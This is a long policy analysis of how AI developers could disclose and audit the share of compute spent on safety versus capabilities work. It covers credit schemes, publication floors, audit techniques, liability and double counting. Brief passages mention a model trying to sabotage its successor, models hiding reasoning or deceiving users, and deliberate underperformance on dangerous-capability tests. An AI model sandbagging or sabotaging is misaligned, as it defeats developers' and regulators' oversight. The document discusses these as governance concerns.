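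Crediting developers for reducing their estimated risk would reward steps that use no extra compute, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to sabotage its successor. It would also reward choosing a safer but less efficient design. However, the group concedes that developers would put pressure on the assessors, that the estimates are subjective, and that a focus on near-term risk might do little for long-run alignment research. Risk estimates are also hard to turn into credits, because assessors would have to work out how much of any reduction came from a particular project. Inputs are easier to credit, but they are a weaker measure of safety.

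### Why equal inputs need not buy equal safety

Two developers that each spend a million H100-hours on safety research would receive the same number of credits, regardless of what the research achieves. One might find a way to detect when its newest model is hiding its reasoning, and publish the method for others to use. The other might repeat an old experiment on an old model and learn nothing new.

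Sharing a safety improvement can matter more than how much a company spends on developing it. Arbel's example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo effectively gave to its competitors in 1959. Volvo credits seat belts with saving more than a million lives, many of them presumably in other companies' cars. Volvo's research budget would have been a very poor measure of that benefit.

The value of a chip-hour also depends on when a developer uses it. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth more once AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment research, the effort to make them act as people intend. An hour of safety compute could then accomplish more than it would today. Returns may also diminish within a project, since the hundredth run of a test usually reveals less than the first. A small developer's first thousand chip-hours could therefore be worth more than a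 large developer's last thousand.

Inputs can still show that a developer gave something up, but treating a million hours from one developer as equivalent to a million from another assumes that the two groups are about equally good at safety research.

### Work that serves both purposes

Some research improves both safety and capabilities. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated post written mainly for capabilities researchers, argues that there are multiple past and present examples and encourages people to look for more. Such research is good for safety, but it is hard to classify when each job has to go in one category, as five kinds of work show.

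In *training from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that refuse to help a poisoner, the main model learns to refuse. But people also prefer answers that are correct and follow instructions, so the same training makes the model more useful. There is no obvious way to divide the chip-hours between safety and usefulness.

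*Interpretability* researchers study the numbers inside a model to learn how it arrives at its answers. They might discover that the model is deceiving its users. They might also discover that some of its parts do nothing, which would let engineers train the next model faster. Often nobody knows at the start of a project which kind it will produce.

Misuse classifiers, which check requests and answers, don't make the main model more capable, though they can make it safe enough to sell. If a developer doubles its number of customers, its classifiers use about twice as much compute, even though each request is no safer than before.

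Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. The AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on AI research tasks to catch deliberate underperformance on tests of those skills. This can leave the developer with a model that is better at AI research.

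Security prevents outsiders from stealing models. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security could increase America's lead over China, because Chinese developers would have less to steal. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, which are their most valuable property. Much of the cost of security is in staff and equipment, which would barely show up in a compute figure.

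### Counting anything that improves capabilities

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. The clearest examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the logged jobs.

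The definition is broad because its purpose is to slow AI progress. Dean and Larsen consider the exact boundary less important than preventing developers from using exempt compute to make large capability gains. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), published on the same day, offers a definition for the same purpose and gives a similar reason. Westover and Sheffield would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave capabilities work uncounted.

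Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest solution would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Restricting all of that work would slow progress, companies would gain nothing by relabelling projects, and experts wouldn't have to argue about what counts. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves developers free to use the rest of their compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

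*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains why restricting large training runs isn't enough. If researchers could keep improving algorithms during the restriction, unused improvements would pile up and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed. Other countries could also steal those improvements. This is a good reason to count small experiments too.

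The main problem with such a broad definition is that it could discourage useful safety research. An interpretability project that happened to make training 1% cheaper would count the same as training a more dangerous model. A developer close to its limit might drop the safety research most relevant to its products and keep research that nobody could apply. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes a much narrower approach. It recommends policies that target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and that move resources away from only the riskiest research.

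Dean and Larsen's rule does not ban mixed research. They estimate the delay under a 15% cap on capabilities compute, and developers could still do mixed research within that cap. That is reasonable when the rule is used as a limit, but less so when it is used to award credits. Mixed research would earn no credits but would compete for chips with research that did, so developers would have an incentive to choose safety projects with no practical use.

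The rule also isn't enough to identify safety work, because serving customers and leaving chips idle fall outside capabilities R&D too. Westover and Sheffield's exemptions include "narrow product development". A scheme that issues safety credits would need to test whether the work improves safety as well as whether it improves capabilities.

The threshold is also somewhat ambiguous. Dean and Larsen's general definition refers to "any positive capabilities effects", but their category of non-capabilities R&D allows minimal effects, and their description of safety work done by running models internally allows effects that aren't significant. The interpretability project above could easily be classified differently depending on which wording is used. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give and that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

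### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal on its blog, had suggested a way to avoid most of this classification. It thought a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since developers know far more about their own work and most projects probably mix the two. Developers would have to publish whatever they did with a minimum share of their compute, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits.

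In the group's example, developers would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving up to 5% for capabilities R&D. Serving customers brings in revenue, but it could also produce training data. Developers would therefore have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others.

The safety floor would start much lower, at around 5%. The group chose this level so that the result would be tolerable even if developers effectively spent the whole 5% on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raise the floor, perhaps to 25%. To prepare, the group recommends a pilot with a floor of roughly 5–20%.

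The two full floors, 70% and 25%, add up to 95%, so the definition of total compute matters. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 7% of the developer's chips are idle. If idle chips counted toward the total, the developer would have only 93% left and couldn't meet both floors. The floors would have to apply to compute in use, or the regulator would have to allow for downtime.

Some published safety work would still improve capabilities. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

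effective capabilities share = C + λS

Here C is the share of compute officially used for capabilities R&D, S is the share used for published safety work, and λ is the fraction of S that helps capabilities as much as direct capabilities work would. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of compute for safety helps capabilities as much as using another 5% for capabilities directly, which makes λ equal to 0.2. With C at 5%, the effective share (C + λS) is then 10%, and it would be 17.5% if λ were 0.5.

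If every safety project improved capabilities even slightly, Dean and Larsen's definition could count as much as 30% of the same developer's compute as capabilities use. That would be twice their 15% cap, even though the developer fully complied with the AI Futures Project's floors.

The group expects publication to keep λ low because a developer that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefits. The argument is convincing for voluntary spending, but weaker for a floor. A developer that has to use 25% of its compute for published research bears that cost whatever it studies, so it will compare projects by their benefits. If a capabilities result is worth $4 million to the developer even after publication, and a safety result costing the same is worth $1 million, the developer would still prefer the capabilities project.

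Publication deters this only if sharing the result removes most of its value. That may be true for a developer that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but it is less likely for one that already publishes its methods, as DeepSeek has done with some of its training.

Publication may also make the safety research less relevant to production models. A developer might avoid using its latest algorithms and production code in safety experiments because publication would reveal them to competitors. Researchers would then test older or simplified systems, and their findings might not apply to the models people use. The AI Futures Project raises this objection itself and describes a trade-off in which stricter publication rules are easier to enforce and deter capabilities research more, but can make the safety work less useful.

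Under the proposal, developers would publish results by default, along with all code except pre-approved redactions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and have instructions to ensure that any capabilities progress became public.

This probably deals with the worst of the problem, but it brings back some of the classification that publication was supposed to avoid, because an auditor has to recognise capabilities progress to make sure that a developer publishes it. The auditor would only have to do this for disputed redactions, though, rather than for every project. A realistic safety experiment may also need a developer's best algorithms, and publishing them would have serious drawbacks however good the auditor is.

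The group considers another approach competitive with its own. Developers would keep the work private, and auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much each developer could gain by using any capabilities findings in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the floor accordingly. This would allow experiments on production systems, but the auditors would in effect have to estimate λ.

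### Listing the fields that qualify

The simplest approach administratively is to list the kinds of research that count. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the memo in which Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes its 25% tax credit, has eight fields:

- AI governance, including oversight and risk management
- AI security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access
- AI safety, described as robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
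- bias and fairness
- alignment with human values
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration

ARI argues that commercial pressure pushes companies to develop rapidly at the expense of safety and security. It cites the fate of OpenAI's Superalignment team and reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. A tax credit would make safety research cheaper without requiring the government to decide how much each developer should do. The Treasury and the tax authority would administer it and could consult technical agencies about definitions.

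To qualify for the credit ARI proposes, a developer would have to raise its spending, publish its findings (with redactions allowed for security), and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. ARI also recommends that the credit expire after ten years, which would force Congress to review it.

The list does not exclude work that improves capabilities. Research on human-AI collaboration could easily include building a better coding assistant, and customers will pay for robustness. All the fields also count equally, so a dollar spent on making an assistant easier to work with earns as much credit as a dollar spent on finding out whether a model is deceiving people. Developers therefore have a reason to choose whichever qualifying research is most profitable.

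Arbel, a law professor who has proposed a similar credit with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal, says the most serious objection to such subsidies is that safety is difficult to separate from capabilities. He replies that their proposal includes attestation and audits. He also thinks it would be irrational for developers to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capabilities research, because they already have all the incentive they need to invest in it and discovery could damage their reputation.

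But relabelling can be simple. Suppose a developer already spends $40 million on training from human feedback and starts calling it alignment research. If that amount counts as new qualifying spending, a 25% credit would give the developer $10 million for changing only its paperwork. The publication requirement would discourage some of this, though ARI asks for findings and not code.

Arbel makes a stronger case for subsidies when he compares them with the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, and the incentive changed where they spent it. Similarly, a safety credit could affect which research team gets the next group of engineers or chips. That would be worthwhile even if some developers claimed credits they didn't deserve, as long as the waste wasn't too great. It would be much more worrying if developers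 could use those credits to justify extra capabilities R&D.

### The hard cases under each rule

The table applies the general wording of the three rules to the five kinds of work above. A detailed rulebook could classify some of them differently.

| Work | Any capabilities effect disqualifies | Publication required | List of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Capabilities work if it makes the model more useful | Counts if the developer publishes it | Qualifies as alignment |
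| Interpretability that speeds up training | Capabilities work | Counts, but rivals get the speed-up too | Qualifies as transparency |
| Running misuse classifiers | Has its own category outside capabilities R&D | Poor fit, since publishing the outputs could expose customers and help attackers | Doubtful, since the credit is for research |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Depends on whether testing produces a more capable model | Counts, but may need heavy redaction | Probably qualifies as AI safety or security |
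| Security research | Not capabilities work, unless it also improves models | Counts, but some details are unsafe to publish | Qualifies as AI security |

Suppose a developer uses 60% of its R&D compute for ordinary capabilities work, 20% for training from human feedback, 10% for interpretability that also speeds up training, 7% for evaluations and 3% for security research. If the evaluations don't make any model more capable, only evaluations and security research fall outside Dean and Larsen's definition, so at most 10% of R&D compute goes to safety work. Under ARI's list, the share is 40%. If the developer is willing to publish only its interpretability work and evaluations, the share under the publication rule is 17%.

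Interpretability research is also hard to classify, because its effect on capabilities may appear only later. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers could report every two weeks. If a project looks like pure safety research in March and leads to faster training in June, the auditor has to decide whether to change the earlier reports. Reclassifying the project would be more accurate, but a developer could then lose credits it had already used. Judging projects by their expected effects would avoid this, though it would give developers a reason to be pessimistic about the practical value of their safety research.

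Misuse classifiers are easier to identify, but developers still shouldn't automatically earn credits for each chip-hour used to run them. It would be odd to allow a developer more capabilities R&D because it had more customers and so more requests to check. Dean and Larsen's separate category at least makes this visible. A crediting scheme could reward improvements to the classifiers and treat the compute used to run them as part of serving customers.

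### What developers report spending

Anthropic's estimate of about 6% for one week in July 2026 was a share of its AI R&D compute, while the AI Futures Project's floors are shares of all compute. If R&D took 68% of Anthropic's total, as in Dean and Larsen's invented example, 6% of R&D would be about 4% of the total. That would be slightly below the proposed starting floor of 5% and about a sixth of the eventual 25%.

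The two floors together would require an even larger change within R&D. If 70% of compute served customers, 30% would be left for research, and at least 25 of those 30 points would have to go to safety. Safety would then take up at least 83% of R&D compute, compared with Anthropic's 6%. Part of that gap could come from different definitions, since the 6% might change considerably depending on whether training from human feedback is counted.

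OpenAI's safety monitoring uses about 20 units of compute for every 100 used by the work it monitors, or about 17% of the combined total (20 out of 120). The share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to monitoring also depends on how much of its work the company monitors, which these figures don't show. It's also unclear whether the monitoring would qualify for ARI's credit, which covers research.

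Arbel states that OpenAI left its Superalignment team with only 1–2% of compute. Since that team no longer exists, the number isn't an estimate of OpenAI's current spending.

ARI's list would cover both safety and security research. In November 2026, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees into those two fields. A compute-based measure might barely reflect that change, particularly if many of them moved to security.

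## Checking that the reported amounts are true

Suppose a developer reports using 100 million H100e-hours, including 4 million on safety work and 15 million on capabilities R&D. The report could be false in two ways. Some of the 4 million safety hours could have gone to something else, or the developer could have used another 20 million hours that it didn't report.

Lifland divides the auditor's job the same way. The auditor confirms that the developer used the visible compute as it claims, and separately that it used no compute the auditor couldn't see.

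The second task matters more for limits than for safety credits. If the 20 million hidden hours went to capabilities R&D, then capabilities R&D actually used 35 million of 120 million hours, or 29%, almost double the reported 15%. But the 4 million hours of safety work still happened, so credits for them would be sound. Credits for unused compute are as vulnerable to hidden hours as limits are, because an auditor can conclude little from an idle chip without knowing about the rest of the fleet.

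### From job logs to a published share

VCAD begins with a database of everything the developer's chips do. In Dean and Larsen's design, each entry records the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also list the code and datasets. Entries for inference list the model and the number of tokens, and include a transcript unless the developer has promised the customer not to keep one.

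The entries also link to one another. A research job's entry links to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started, so an auditor can trace a large batch of automated experiments back to one request. A monitoring system's entry links to the work it monitors. In the sample database, the entries for a misuse classifier and one customer's job both list 41 million tokens, as expected if the classifier read everything in that job.

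One sample entry shows why an auditor needs more than the log. It records 12,400 hours on Nvidia's GB200 for a script called "evals.py". The name suggests safety testing, but the job also used reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that developers use for both training and testing. To classify the job, someone would have to read the code to see what it did with the results.

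The developer then converts the hours to a common unit, using published weights for each type of chip, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and other work.

The auditor also has to estimate how much compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. This helps check the log, because used and idle hours should add up to the hours available. For example, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 30 million and the auditor can confirm 2.4 million idle hours, 1.2 million are unexplained, or 3.6% of the total. The cause might be a logging fault, but if safety takes 4% of compute, the gap is nearly as large as the developer's entire safety programme.

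Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks as a percentage breakdown. In their invented example, the breakdown is 64% capabilities R&D, 19% serving customers, 2% customer traffic that feeds into training, 4% safeguard classifiers, 4% other R&D and 7% idle chips.

The disclosure would also explain the method, give the chip weights and an estimated error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities R&D, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

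A sample of 30 is small, but it can be enough to catch mislabelling. If 10% of the compute in that category is mislabelled, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent draws hits a mislabelled project (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45%, rising to 97% after six reports, or 12 weeks, if the mislabelling continues. These figures assume that whoever examines the project recognises the problem. Members of the public would have only the developer's description, whereas an auditor could read the code.

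The last step is an audit, for which the AI Futures Project wants auditors to have extensive access inside the company, much like a privileged employee's. Auditors given only a spreadsheet could do little more than check the arithmetic, but with this access they could trace a job from the published percentage back to the log entry, the code and the person who ran it.

Dean and Larsen expect that a disclosure with legal consequences would also lead the company to check more internally, since the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. They still see a risk that executives deceive the auditor, or that staff conceal something from the executives. Teams might also drift towards whatever makes the numbers look good, without anyone making a plainly false statement.

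### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give developers strong reasons to understate their capabilities work. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to understate.

They based the estimate on their judgement of how well those measures would work, not on results from trial audits. They published the proposal quickly and have low confidence in its details, including this figure. Lifland, who makes the broader case for VCAD, rates his confidence in those arguments as "medium".

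Their headline figure of 6% is also ambiguous. It could be six percentage points, 6% of whatever number the developer reports, or the share of the developer's compute that is missing from the report. The table applies each reading to a reported safety share of 4% and a reported capabilities share of 15%, which is Dean and Larsen's proposed cap. The last row assumes that all the missing compute went to capabilities R&D.

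| Meaning of "6% error" | True safety share if the report gives 4% | True capabilities share if the report gives 15% | Highest reported share that guarantees compliance with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six percentage points either way | 0–10% | 9–21% | 9% |
| 6% of the reported figure either way | 3.8–4.2% | 14.1–15.9% | 14.2% |
| 6% of all compute is missing | 3.8% | 20.1% | 9.6% |

An error of six percentage points would make the safety figure almost useless. If a developer used 500 million H100e-hours in a year and reported 20 million of them as safety work, the true amount could be anything from zero to 50 million. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, the range is only 18.8 to 21.2 million, which is probably good enough for most purposes.

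Dean and Larsen aim to verify a slowdown, so their figure is probably meant for capabilities compute. The safety category is much smaller, so an auditor might be able to measure it more precisely by examining most of its projects. A scheme that issues safety credits would therefore need a separate error estimate for safety work.

It also matters whether the errors are random. If each two-week report were off by six points in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel over a year, and the average of 26 reports would typically be off by about 1.2 points (6 ÷ √26). But a developer near a cap has a reason to resolve every doubtful case in the same direction, and those errors wouldn't cancel however many reports it published.

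How much error to accept is partly a political decision. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares AI verification with the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. On-site inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides couldn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

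A regulator could similarly accept a possible error of six percentage points, pay for better auditing, or set the cap low enough to leave a margin. To be sure of keeping true capabilities use below 15%, it would have to set the reported limit at 9%. An honest developer would then give up six points of compute because others might underreport their use.

### Evidence from outside the developer's logs

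An auditor can't find missing compute by studying the log more carefully. That takes records from someone else, or physical evidence.

Suppliers are the most obvious source of evidence, because developers rent much of their compute and the companies that provide it know how many chips they delivered and when. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists large deals from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and AMD. An auditor could ask each supplier to confirm the chips it provided, much as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances.

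Bills alone would not be enough to verify reported compute use. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of use, so a payment doesn't prove that the chips ran. Nscale bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so its bills track the capacity supplied more closely, but they still don't show what the chips did. The filing also mentions deals without describing them, so an auditor couldn't treat the eight named companies as a complete list.

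Google and SpaceXAI supply Anthropic with computing power but also develop competing models, so Anthropic might not want them to know much about how it uses their chips. An auditor could ask them for delivery records without telling them how Anthropic had classified the work.

For chips that a developer owns, the auditor can use an *inventory*, a list of each chip and its location. The auditor would compare the list with purchase records and visit data centres to check a sample of the chips. This is ordinary stocktaking and needs no new technology. It works best when the auditor also has sales records from the chipmakers, because those can reveal purchases missing from the developer's list.

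Power use is a useful check on reported compute use. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. A fleet of 100,000 busy chips then draws 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. If half the chips were idle, the fleet would draw 40 megawatts, so a false claim that half were idle would be obvious. If 7% were idle, it would draw 65.8 megawatts. That smaller difference from 70 is much harder to interpret, because power use also varies with the kind of work the chips are doing.

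Electricity is more useful for finding large sites that a developer hasn't declared. War on the Rocks notes that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could compel their operators to produce usage logs. But an auditor couldn't tell from the electricity bill whether a site was training a more dangerous model or testing an old one for safety.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute as verifiable today or in the near future. That seems right for the amount, at least where suppliers cooperate. Allocation is harder to verify because it depends on what the work was for.

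### Re-running work and signed measurements

An auditor can check what a job did by running part of it again. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model. The auditor could start from one copy, use the code and data in the log to repeat the training up to the next copy, and compare the result with that copy. If training took 7 million chip-hours, repeating 1% of it would take 70,000.

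An auditor who re-runs a developer's code has to decide how much the results may differ from the original, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. Re-running can show that the code and data produced the result, but not that the developer ran nothing else or that an experiment belonged in the safety category.

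For selected jobs, an auditor inside the company could do this now if the developer kept the necessary files. Doing it for an auditor whom the developer doesn't trust with its secrets is much harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a way to do so:

1. Devices on the network record evidence of which jobs ran on the developer's chips.
2. The developer keeps the records and gives the auditor a signed *hash* of them. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file afterwards, recalculating the hash gives a different string.
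3. The auditor later picks some of the records at random.
4. The developer enters those records into a secure computer, which produces a report in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

The auditor learns only what is in the report, so code and customer data stay private. The hashes prevent the developer from rewriting its records once it knows which ones the auditor has chosen. The auditor selects records at random, so it doesn't have to examine all of them. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300).

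*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents the same system as an alternative to building special chips that both sides trust. This could save years of hardware development, but the secure computer would need to be trustworthy instead, because the developer relies on it not to leak anything and the auditor relies on it to report accurately. The two sides would also have to define what counts as safety work in the agreed format, because the system doesn't define it.

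Signed measurements from chips could eventually give stronger evidence. Some chips can already run software in a protected area and produce a signed statement, called an *attestation*, about the conditions it ran in. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk by a supplier of such technology, describes conventional attestations as proof of confidentiality and of the computing environment. The supplier says its product also proves which computation ran and whether it followed the rules, but this is a company's claim about its own product and needs independent testing.

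Neither kind of proof can yet measure safety compute. Researchers have designed hardware that would sit between a chip and the network and count the operations in a training run, but developers would have to install it across all their chips. IFP recommends that the US government build a fully verifiable data centre and fund verification research programmes at the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which suggests that the technology is not ready.

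Supplier records, inventories, power meters and internal logs could support a first version of VCAD, but verification between parties that distrust each other needs more development. War on the Rocks argues that each additional check may expose valuable information, and that protecting that information leaves more uncertainty. For example, a developer might accept a count of its chips but refuse to let an outsider read its training code, even though reading the code would settle the most important disputes.

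### Who could do the auditing

A compute audit requires two sets of skills that few organisations combine. Accountants can trace a total back to invoices and confirm it with suppliers, but most couldn't tell an interpretability experiment from a method for speeding up training. Researchers who test AI models could probably make that distinction, but may have little experience of auditing company records. A joint team seems the most realistic option, with a government body taking part if the results affect legal obligations.

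Outside evaluators of AI models have no uniform set of rules, and they face a power imbalance and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A compute auditor would share those problems but have an easier technical job. Evaluators try to predict how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested, whereas a compute auditor mostly has to establish how a company has already used its compute.

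Auditors also need a standard to audit against. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of open guidelines for counting compute and costs, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Without a common standard, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own method, but two developers that pass their audits could still have counted different things. Work on auditing AI developers also often covers more than compute. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) deals with outside assessment of safety and security practices.

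Governments have already used outside oversight of AI chips in some export deals. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) draws on one such arrangement, for the Abu Dhabi company G42, and proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of how the US approves AI deployments abroad. It leaves open who would accredit the overseers, how to control their conflicts of interest and who would be liable for their mistakes. Alvarez & Marsal helped design and implement the G42 arrangement, as the paper discloses, so it has an interest in more such arrangements.

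In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues against letting AI developers choose among competing private auditors. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if they didn't like a rating. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for inaccurate ratings were small and came years later, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

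Scholl writes about auditors who would certify that AI systems meet safety standards, but the argument applies at least as well to compute. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who classifies doubtful projects as capabilities work will be less popular than one who accepts the developer's labels. The threat of penalties may not change this much. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after Enron collapsed, but governments have since been reluctant to let large accounting firms fail.

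A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a common fee, so that they would no longer gain customers by being lenient. It could also have a second auditor repeat a random part of each audit. Neither step would ensure that auditors are competent.

Employees are another source of evidence. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify a compute allocation if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, though it would still prefer auditors inside the companies. A large undeclared project would probably need many people, any of whom could report it. Whistleblowing would help less with borderline classifications, since employees may sincerely believe their project is safety research.

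### What a false report would cost

Dean and Larsen recommend starting with California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer made compute disclosures part of its framework, a false disclosure could violate the law.

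The penalty is small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic's compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour, so the maximum fine would pay for half an hour of compute. If a developer filed 26 false reports in a year and each counted as one violation, the fines would total at most $26 million. Misreporting 1% of Anthropic's compute for a year would conceal about $180 million of spending. An investigation could hurt a developer much more by damaging its reputation, but SB 53's fines alone don't seem large enough to deter a false report.

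Dean and Larsen therefore want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company over material misstatements in the documents it files when it sells shares to the public, and the damages can be far larger than $1 million.

But securities law protects investors. If a developer claims to use 10% of its compute for safety and uses only 5%, its shareholders might even make more money. They would have a strong case only if the false figure mattered to the share price and they lost money when the truth came out. The people who would bear the risk from too little safety work generally couldn't sue on that basis. Financial disclosure is also a weaker check on companies that haven't sold shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman has said that OpenAI won't go public in 2026.

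The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker on liability, but it could put auditors inside the right companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

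CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor's job is to monitor model safety, including whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments don't require it to check how much compute went to safety. The companies could add that task later, which would be easier once an auditor had access to their systems.

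### What developers had disclosed by December 2026

No developer appears to have published a VCAD by early December 2026. The nearest thing is probably Anthropic's own figure of about 6% of R&D compute for one week in July.

Anthropic's share-sale documents cover a longer period and give compute use in dollars. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers accounted for about 27% of its compute spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, and up to 7% to free access to Claude. Anthropic pools its compute across all uses and doesn't explain in the filing how it divides the spending among them.

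The 66% includes safety research, which has no separate figure. If the July estimate held for the whole half-year and a dollar bought the same amount of compute for every use, safety would have taken about 4% of Anthropic's total compute. Both assumptions are doubtful, but this calculation uses an R&D share based on a real company's accounts instead of an invented one.

In November, OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its models in the first stage of training had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same, Zvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. OpenAI proposed using it to pace AI development. It could help outsiders see how quickly models are improving, but not how much compute the company used or how much of that compute went to safety.

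## Double counting, and crediting work that would have been done anyway

Auditors might confirm that two developers each used 100,000 H100e-hours for safety research, but the combined total could still be only 100,000 if both counted the same compute. And if both would have done the work anyway, issuing credits for it produces no additional safety research.

Most of the evidence on both problems comes from carbon markets. A carbon credit, often called an offset, normally represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company or country that buys the credit can count it against its own emissions.

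### Three ways to count twice

Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus, in *Addressing the risk of double counting emission reductions under the UNFCCC*, describe double issuance and double claiming as the most important forms of double counting. The glossary in Oeko-Institut's *What makes a high quality carbon credit* adds double use.

*Double issuance* happens when two credits are issued for the same emission reduction. For example, households with efficient cookstoves burn less wood, so nearby forests keep more of their trees. A project that hands out stoves can earn credits for those trees, and so can a project that protects the forest. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) warn of this risk because more than half of cookstove projects are in areas with forest-protection projects.

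*Double claiming* happens when two parties count the same reduction towards their targets. Usually, a buyer holds the only credit for the reduction and deducts those tonnes from its own emissions, while the country where the project is located also counts the reduction by reporting lower emissions.

*Double use* happens when the holder submits one unit twice, for example to two regulators.

Safety work could be double counted in three ways. A developer could register one experiment with two schemes and receive two sets of credits. It could sell a credit and still count the hours behind it towards its own obligation. Or it could submit the same credit to both a regulator and an industry group.

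The harm from double counting depends on what the credits are used for. Climate Focus' *Double Claiming and Corresponding Adjustments* (2023) describes double counting as particularly harmful when buyers may use credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Similarly, if two developers both publicize a joint safety experiment, the public only gets an inflated idea of their safety work, but if both use it to cover capabilities R&D above a limit, half of that extra R&D has no safety work behind it.

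### Whose hours are they?

A scheme can prevent most double counting by assigning every hour of chip time to one party before it issues credits. A sensible starting point is to assign each hour to whoever gave up the use of the chips, usually the party that paid for them.

Suppose Alder owns a data centre and rents 100,000 H100e-hours to Birch, which uses them for safety research. If Alder reports the hours because the work ran on its chips, and Birch reports them because it chose and paid for the work, they are counted twice. The customer should count them, and the cloud provider should list them only as capacity supplied to others. Google and Amazon are in Alder's position when they supply compute to Anthropic.

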